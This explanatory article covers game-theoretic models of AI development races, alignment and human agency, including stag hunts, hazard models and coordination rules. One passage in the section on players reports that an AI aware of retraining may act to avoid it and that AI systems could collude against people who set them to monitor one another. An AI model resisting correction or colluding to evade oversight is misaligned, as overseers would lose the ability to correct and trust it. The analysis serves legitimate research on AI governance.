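# Game theory of AI alignment and its consequences for human agency

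## Who the players are and what human agency means

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For about a decade researchers have applied it to AI alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals people intend it to pursue. A company that builds such a system watches its rivals, a government that regulates the company watches other governments, and the people who use the system have to guess how all of them will behave. The outcome depends on these decisions as well as on good engineering. Rational players can together produce outcomes that none of them intended, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition of the subject. Studying these games therefore also means studying human agency, the ability of people, singly or together, to decide outcomes that affect them and to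 reverse those decisions later.

### The four kinds of player

Developers are the companies that build AI systems. They choose how fast to work, how much to spend on testing, and whether to hold back a product that looks unsafe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mostly treat developers as if they wanted only profit. The three, who then worked at the AI company OpenAI, used this as a worst case and did not believe it of real companies. They warned that treating companies this way can help make it true. Even a company that wants only profit has reasons to take care, since buyers avoid dangerous products and courts award damages. The reward for being first gives it a reason to take less care. Askell and colleagues assume this reward is at least moderate, but grant that it may not exist.

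Users are the people, firms and public bodies that choose which system to use and how much to delegate to it, meaning which decisions it makes or carries out for them. They want good results but can rarely tell a safe system from an unsafe one. They could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but this is a poor plan if an accident might be irreversible.

Governments play one game with developers and another with each other. At home they set rules and penalties for developers, but they too lack information. A regulator who cannot measure a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, and a company that dislikes the result can move abroad. In the game between governments, each chooses whether to push its own AI industry ahead or hold it back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that states in that contest mainly want survival, prosperity and position.

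*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) counts an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so AI systems can be players whether or not they have experiences. A robot is an agent while it is running, but no longer one after it has been melted down for scrap. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists some ways AI systems differ from human players that matter for the theory. Developers can retrain a system whose behaviour they dislike, which changes its goals in the middle of the game, and a system that is aware of this may act to avoid it. A system might also prove to another system what it is going to do by showing it part of its code or written reasoning, which people cannot do for each other. The same ability could help AI systems collude against the people who set them to check on one another.

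### Games, payoffs and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* formally defines a game as a set of players, a list of strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values that outcome. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do.

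Most games have no dominant strategy. For those games, the central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left for the other shop would sit alone. The example also shows that the concept identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict which of them the friends will reach.

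In the next example, two laboratories each choose whether to be careful or fast. The payoffs are illustrative and can be read as billions of dollars of expected profit. Laboratory A's payoff comes first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 5 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Fast is A's dominant strategy because it earns more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and earn 1 each, although both could have earned 3 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Albert Tucker with the later story about prison sentences.

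If buyers start to punish a laboratory that rushes while its rival takes care, the rushing laboratory's payoff falls from 5 to, say, 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by being careful if B is careful, but still does best by being fast if B is fast. Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two equilibria, a good one where both are careful and a bad one where both are fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

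### Why the remedies differ

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the assurance game, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from rushing, so being careful is better when *p* exceeds one half. Inspections, shared test results or a record of kept promises solve the problem if they raise *p* above that point. Reducing the loss from being careful alone also helps. If the careful laboratory still received 0.5 when its rival rushed, the threshold would fall from one half to one third. Askell and colleagues use the same comparison of expected values to identify five factors that favour cooperation: trust, a high value of mutual care, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from rushing alone, and a bad result when everyone rushes.

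In the prisoner's dilemma, speed always brings a laboratory more than care does. If its rival is careful with probability *p*, speed brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*) and care brings 3*p*, so even a laboratory that is certain its rival will be careful gains by rushing. Somebody has to change the payoffs to make care the better choice. A fine of 3 on any laboratory that goes fast would do this, since speed would then bring 2 against a careful rival and −2 against a fast one, while care would still bring 3 and 0. But a fine needs an authority with power over both players. A government has that power over two companies in its own country, but no authority has it over two great powers.

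Enforcement can work without punishment. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of dividing a cake between two greedy eaters. If one cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter's own greed leads to an equal division, so the rule changes what the players do without changing what they want.

Commitment, which lies between trust and fines, is a promise or arrangement that penalizes or prevents a later change of mind, so that others can rely on it. Suppose A binds itself to be careful exactly if B is. In either game, B then gets 3 if it is careful and 1 if it isn't, so it chooses care. Once B has done so, A has no reason to break its word in the assurance game, where that would bring it 2 instead of 3, but in the prisoner's dilemma breaking it would bring 5, so the commitment has to hold despite that temptation.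 Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rate a public statement as a relatively weak form of commitment, because it puts only the speaker's reputation at stake. OpenAI made such a statement in 2018, when it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI before it did.

Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman hold that a race between states towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is an assurance game, because a state would prefer to refrain if it expected its rival to do the same. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends on how bad a loss of control over AI would be compared with the prize for winning. Askell and colleagues point out that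 whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. This would favour enforcement in all cases if enforcement were cheap and regulators were well informed, but Askell and colleagues doubt that regulators are well informed.

These labels deserve some suspicion. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks by the games that could describe them. The model classed 604 as truly strategic and matched each of these with about three different games on average, partly because its instructions told it to be inclusive. Still, calling a situation a prisoner's dilemma makes a substantive claim about payoffs that can be wrong.

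### Games that repeat, and strategies that spread

Laboratories interact repeatedly, so each can respond later to what the other does now. This gives them a reason to behave well that a single round lacks. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory could stay careful until the other rushes, and then rush in every later round. If there is always a one-half chance of another round, the laboratories can expect two rounds in all. Constant care then earns an expected 3 + 3 = 6, and rushing at once earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the chance of continuing is any higher, constant care earns more. The laboratories can therefore have enough reason to stay careful without a fine, provided that each can see what the other did and the game is likely enough to continue. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress in AI would weaken this incentive, because a race that a single leap can decide is close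 to a game with one round.

Repetition can also create a dilemma where a single round has none. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a race game in which two unsafe companies earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn only 1 each, so within a round neither company has reason to regret being unsafe. But each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end of the race. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 each, while two that never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, which is less than 59 once the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent.

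An evolutionary game does not assume that players calculate. Strategies with higher payoffs spread because others copy them or because firms using other strategies go out of business. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes such strategies as ones that "reproduce" more rapidly. Imagine many laboratories that meet in pairs at random, with a share *x* of them careful. In the assurance game, careful laboratories earn 3*x* on average and fast ones earn *x* + 1, so care spreads if more than half the laboratories start out careful and dies out if fewer do. In the prisoner's dilemma, care dies out unless every laboratory starts out careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies AI races this way, with one strategy that always follows safety precautions and another that never does.

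### Whose goals the system serves

So far, "careful" has meant careful about accidents. But a system that works exactly as intended can still do harm, depending on whose intentions it serves. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment that people often conflate. Direct alignment means that a system pursues the goals of its operator, the person or body that runs and controls it, regardless of the effect on other people. Social alignment means that it pursues goals consistent with those of society more broadly, including the welfare of everyone it affects.

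In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wants. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on his social network, learns that it is making them more politically polarised, and carries on. His system does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the same software behaviour is a failure of direct alignment.

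The harm to Mark's users and their fellow citizens is an externality, which is a harm or benefit of one player's choice that falls on others. Externalities explain how obedient systems can leave everyone with less say. Suppose ten firms each have an AI system write thousands of letters to a public consultation. Each firm gains influence worth 3 and drowns out the other nine, who lose 0.5 each. When all ten do it, each ends up with 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. A firm that stopped alone would fall to −4.5. Every system has served its operator faithfully, but the officials can no longer tell what anybody thinks.

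Katzke and Futerman describe a more drastic case, in which a government project builds a superintelligence that defeats every rival force and obeys perfectly. The few people who give it orders would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as its enemies, which would make a coup far easier. Soldiers are supposed to refuse illegal orders, and a perfectly obedient system would remove that check. The argument assumes that one system could overpower everything else. If AI gives only a modest advantage, its obedience concentrates power less.

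Social alignment would only partly solve this problem, because society often has no single set of goals to align with. Majority votes can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system respect the rankings on which people broadly agree, and they observe that larger groups agree on less. They also consider a perfectly altruistic operator who runs the system for everyone's good. If that operator misreads what people want, or people change their minds, the operator becomes a dictator unless some democratic process can correct the course. AI could therefore serve a population well for years while the population has no power over it.

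### Three levels of human agency

For this reason it helps to consider agency separately from welfare, and to do so for a single user, an organisation, and the public acting through government. Korinek and Balwit make a similar division when they discuss alignment at the level of a group, a country and the world, though they ask whose norms a system respects rather than who decides.

An individual user has agency if she can choose whether a system makes a decision for her, understands enough to refuse its suggestion, and can take the decision back later. If she has forgotten how to do the task herself, she may be unable to take the decision back, even if she still has the formal right to.

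An organisation has agency if the people responsible for it can determine what AI systems do on its behalf and can change course. Even then, it may have little control over the outcome. Each of the two laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma is free to be careful, but neither can ensure that both are.

The public has agency if it can permit, forbid or stop a use of AI through its government, and can change that choice at a later election. When the effects cross borders, the public also exercises this agency through agreements between governments.

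Gains at one level may be losses at another. A fine on fast laboratories takes an option away from each company, but it gives the public a say and brings both companies an outcome they prefer. Conversely, a manager who delegates routine approvals to an AI system frees her afternoon, but if managers everywhere do the same, AI systems may become part of every decisive coalition (a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision).

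### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem's conclusions depend on assumptions that it doesn't prove. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* as leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development. They prove that whether two firms race depends on the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is low, the firms will race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back. If it is high, they can sustain restraint but not all-out racing in the equilibria the paper compares. The proof assumes that there are two firms and that safety research advances at a steady pace whatever they do. It doesn't establish how high the hazard is. When modellers do put in a figure for risk, their conclusion is only as reliable as that figure. Roussel and colleagues, for example, set the risk of catastrophe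 from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

Experiments with people are good at showing causes because the investigator can fix the payoffs and change one thing at a time, but the players risk only small sums and do not run companies. Experiments with language models are easy to repeat, but what they show depends on the question. If AI systems will negotiate and compete on people's behalf, their play in a test is a direct, if artificial, sample of that behavior. The models are doubtful stand-ins for people, however. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models settle on extreme policies in a race game where people vary more.

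Records of use show what people do with AI outside staged situations. They do not show what the same people would have done without it, since those who hand a task to AI have chosen to. A log of accepted suggestions also looks the same whether the user weighed them or clicked through. The conduct of companies and governments has the highest stakes but provides the fewest cases, and those cases differ in many ways. Public statements need particular care because a call for restraint is itself a strategic move, since a company that is behind gains if the leader slows down. Holding back a finished product is better evidence of what a company wants, because it costs the company money.

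## Models of developers competing on speed and safety

Real developers can vary how careful they are, for example by choosing how much computing power to spend on safety research or how long to hold back a finished system. The two laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma can only be careful or fast, but four models published between 2013 and 2026 treat speed and safety as matters of degree. In each model, competition can push developers into risks that all of them would reject if they could decide together. The models differ on when this happens, whether it helps if rivals can see one another's progress, and whether fewer developers would be safer.

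### A race settled in one move

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing one.

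A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect just under *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. The runner-up therefore has no incentive to undercut the leader's safety level enough to win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1.

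With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which would give it the same expected payoff as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the 0.25 it expects from letting the leader win. If neither team has a lead, both take no precautions.

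If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

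In the model, the risk of disaster can depend heavily on what teams know about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the probability of disaster is zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. It is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own and 42 per cent if every team knows them all. With five teams, it is 60 per cent in the first case and about 67 per cent in the other two. Armstrong and colleagues thought the first case was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their systems constantly and publish many of the scores, so this case, the safest in the model, probably no longer applies.

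There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that range up to 6, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five.

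The most doubtful assumption is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot change that level after seeing a rival cut corners or after a near miss.

### A budget split between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching AGI sooner and making it safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the human level. In the model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

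In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm if the number of firms is below a critical threshold. Above that threshold, firms race even though the expected value is negative.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 0.3 probability of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30, and otherwise earns the winner 10. The expected value of building it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build AGI regardless, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 9 and has no chance of winning. A firm that joins with an even chance of winning can expect to lose 9 − 3.5 = 5.5. Joining is better, although both firms would be better off if neither built AGI. In an account of the research from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe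 would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The expected loss of 9 appears on both sides of the comparison, so the firm would still join if the loss were 90. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff, it drops out of the condition for when to deploy, and a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone.

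That conclusion assumes that the firm's choice does not affect the probability of catastrophe. If joining raised that probability from 0.3 to 0.45, the firm's expected payoff would be 0.5 × 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 30 = −10.75, which is worse than staying out. So whether a large risk deters firms from racing depends on how much each firm's choice changes the risk.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the risk when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, but increases the risk when the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also find that a firm can gain by credibly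 committing to go slowly, because its competitors should respond by slowing down.

The model's assumption of a fixed pool of resources fits the industry least well. A new laboratory usually brings its own investors and buys its own chips, so it enlarges the pool as well as dividing it.

### The prize and the shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories that each bring their own computing power, and considers two possible reasons they go so fast. The first is the contest for commercial leadership, which rewards arriving early. The second is that a catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin them all, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go (the hazard externality).

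The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts a constant share of its computing power into making its AI more capable and 5 per cent into safety research, and it serves customers with the rest. The hazard rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. At the end of the period each surviving laboratory holds a business of fixed value, and one of them also wins a prize. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

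| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
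| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from how each laboratory weighs one more month of delay. Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard when all three laboratories take an extra month. A laboratory that delays alone reduces the hazard by only *V*/3, because each contributes a third of it. The extra month lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent because its profits come later, and by another 2.5 per cent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay only if *V*/3 exceeds 2.75 per cent, so *V* must exceed about 8.3 per cent.

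When a common rule makes all laboratories wait together, their odds of winning stay the same, each gets the full benefit *V*, and the only loss from a month's delay is the 0.25 per cent. Racing laboratories therefore require 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as they would if they decided jointly. If arriving early brought no reward but laboratories still decided alone, each would require 0.75 per cent.

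The share of the race attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent, but there is no single correct way to divide the result between the two causes because they multiply each other.

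Most of the important figures in this scenario are inputs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The 18 months are therefore not a prediction. The 69 months are an output, but they depend on the other numbers. If the takeoff period at full speed lasts 36 months instead, the common rule extends it to 84. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

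The calibration fails when the probability is below about 11.8 per cent, because no strength of contest produces the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that the probability given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which is reasonable but leaves the size of the difference unknown.

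The model depends most on the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Gan fits the rate of this growth to another figure from the same scenario rather than estimating it from data. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong the danger, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Gan also calculates what happens if one laboratory alone adopts the very low research share set by the common rule. Its two rivals cut their own shares from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories. Most of this reduction comes from removing one of the three sources of danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent.

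Gan's model casts doubt on the hope that competitors will follow a laboratory that commits to going slowly. When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, but speed up if the prize is small. With three laboratories and the assumed prize, the two effects cancel exactly.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits could push laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall only to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories would put all their remaining computing power into capability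 research. The same share under a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change the laboratories' speed. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

### Firms that can respond to each other

Developers in these three models set their course once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing, or deliberately slowing development, here means that the firms advance together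 exactly at the threshold.

A firm's profit rises at a rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a rate β with each unit of its rival's. When both firms advance together, their profits grow at the net rate α − β. Suppose this net rate is 0.10 a year at full speed, the firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year, and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed. Both firms start at the threshold and earn 1 a year.

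Each firm earns profits of 1 now and discounts future profits at 0.15 a year. If the firms pace, their profits grow at 0.05 a year with no risk of disaster, and each firm's future is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If they race, their profits grow at 0.10 a year, but a disaster may end those profits. With a constant hazard λ, each firm's future is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ). Pacing together is worth more than racing together if the hazard is above 0.05, or about 5 per cent a year.

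This threshold describes what the firms would prefer if they had to move together. Fudenberg and Koh derive two other cutoffs for firms that decide separately. The lower one, (1 − *g*)(α − β), determines whether permanent pacing can be an equilibrium, and under a constant hazard it is also 0.05. This is because a firm can always race alone. Its own capability then determines the danger, exactly as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much because its rival cannot be ahead of it. Each firm can thus guarantee itself the value of racing, so permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium when that value exceeds the value of pacing.

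The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, determines whether racing in every situation is an equilibrium. It depends on the full benefit α that a firm gets from its own capability. With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, the cutoff is 0.10. Above that cutoff, a firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Is permanent pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing in every situation an equilibrium? |
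|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 10 | Yes | No |

At a hazard of 0.08, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in an assurance game. Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A leader that slows down alone is safer only briefly, until its rival catches up and raises the danger again. In one numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, slowing down alone leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off than racing from the start.

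Firms can pace themselves by having whichever is ahead pause until the other catches up, after which both move with the threshold. They can also maintain the agreed pace by threatening to race permanently if either departs from it. Neither method works at every stage. When its capability is already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to race, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. Firms that delay restraint may therefore become unwilling to adopt it later.

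Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's systems only after a fixed delay, when the systems go into public use. A firm could race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it gained. The firms cannot sustain pacing if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and they can sustain it with any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers used here, the delay can be up to about eight years at a hazard of 0.08, about two years at 0.06, and little more than two months at 0.051, which is just above the lower cutoff. A joint race remains possible in every case.

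One remedy they suggest is an outside evaluator who works inside each company and reports on its progress before release. Faster safety research would also help, because a company that paces itself would give up less speed. If the threshold moved at 0.8 of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.02 and 0.04.

The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, which seems unlikely. Suppose one firm thinks it is 0.08 and the other 0.03. The second firm values racing at 1/0.08 = 12.5 and pacing at 10, so it races whatever the first firm does. Gan cites estimates of the probability of catastrophe that range from 5 to 75 per cent. They don't all measure the same thing, but they suggest that disagreement of this size is normal.

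### Does information help?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that developers are usually more dangerous when they know more about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that visible progress makes restraint easier. These results are compatible because information affects developers' behavior differently in the two models.

In the one-move race, a team learns its rival's capability before it makes its only choice. If the rival is close, the team cuts its precautions, and there is no later round in which anyone could punish it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines a similar race and finds that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover they are close may enter a race to the bottom. In the model with continuous responses, a firm sees what its rival is doing now and can respond. This information lets the firm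 check whether its rival is keeping a promise to go slowly.

AI companies release systems again and again, so the model with responses seems the better guide, unless a single leap could decide the race.

Publishing research findings changes who is ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. All of them then work from the same frontier, so none can arrive first and the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, since each laboratory's research speeds up arrival and adds to the danger in the same proportion for all. The laboratories slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

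In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams that are exactly level take no precautions, because a level team can still get ahead by cutting safety. Under ideal openness, nothing a team does will put it ahead. Real openness is only partial. Gan notes that laboratories publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. This could bring competitors close together while still rewarding whoever takes the last step first, which might be worse than secrecy. Neither model covers this case. Gan also treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out the deliberate harm that outsiders might do with published findings.

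### Are fewer developers safer?

In three of the models, fewer developers are usually safer, though for different reasons and under different conditions. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get the result by dividing a fixed pool of resources. Gan gets it because each additional laboratory is another rival from which to take the prize. His main calculation keeps the total danger at a given speed the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, each may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he computes, from one laboratory to five.

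In Gan's scenario, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 per cent, while a common rule lowers it to 6 per cent with all three still operating. A single laboratory would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it would have no competitors and would bear all of the industry's losses itself.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that a merger might not end the race, because teams inside one project could keep racing each other and foreign competitors would remain. A single project would also put its systems under the control of a few people, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman describe in their argument about coups. None of the four models accounts for the harm from that concentration of power, so they support having fewer developers only as a way to reduce accidents.

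Gan points out two problems with a common rule: competition law may restrict agreements between rival companies, and a laboratory could gain by secretly breaking the rule. His model contains no prices, so it cannot show whether customers would benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a less restrictive option, a publicly supported developer that puts safety before speed. In some circumstances, its presence makes private firms more cautious too.

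### What developers can choose, and who bears the loss

Each developer in these models controls its own speed, but how much that control affects the outcome varies widely. A leader can choose complete safety without losing the race if its lead is big enough and its rival is not too hostile. One of three equal laboratories can remove only part of the danger, however much it gives up. When the hazard lies between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs, a firm can get the outcome it prefers only if its rival expects its restraint and responds to it.

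A binding limit on speed can therefore help developers reach an outcome they prefer, as the fine did in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account, Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a company may sincerely want industry-wide rules even while it races without them, because the rules would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. However, a company that is merely behind its competitors would also say it wants such rules.

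The public makes no decisions in any of the four models, and the firms do not consider its losses when making theirs. Gan's common rule serves the laboratories' joint interest, leaving out both what customers would gain from faster progress and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The 6 per cent risk that remains under the rule is therefore the level that suits the laboratories. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only effect of a disaster is to end the firms' profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any wider losses into account.

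The omission matters most when the hazard looks low to the firms. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, both firms in the worked example prefer to race, and each gains about 1.1 years' worth of its starting profit. The probability of disaster within ten years is then 33 per cent. Suppose a disaster would also cost other people an amount *L*. Other people's expected loss, discounted at the firms' rate of 0.15, is 0.04*L*/(0.15 + 0.04), or about 0.21*L*. Leaving aside what customers gain from faster AI, this loss exceeds the firms' combined gain of 2.2 years' profit if *L* is more than about eleven years of one firm's starting profit. The public would then be better off with pacing, but the firms would not choose it even if they could make a perfectly reliable agreement.

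## Models of governments racing, deterring and making agreements

States, unlike companies, have no authority above them that can limit how fast they all develop AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states in this position put their own strength first, because threats can appear suddenly and help may not come. A state may also fear for its independence if it loses the race, whereas a company would lose customers. Prestige can add to the pressure, as research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests it did in the space race.

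The losses from accidents also cross borders. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the 1977–78 influenza epidemic, whose virus probably came from a research laboratory. A state that stays out of a race can still suffer from an accident in the country that wins it.

### To hold back or to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two states that each choose once between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by moving resources away from reducing risk. The state that gets AGI first receives the larger prize, and the other receives a smaller benefit from adopting it later. The states are equally likely to be first if they choose the same pace, but a state that accelerates alone has the better chance.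 If either accelerates, both states' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

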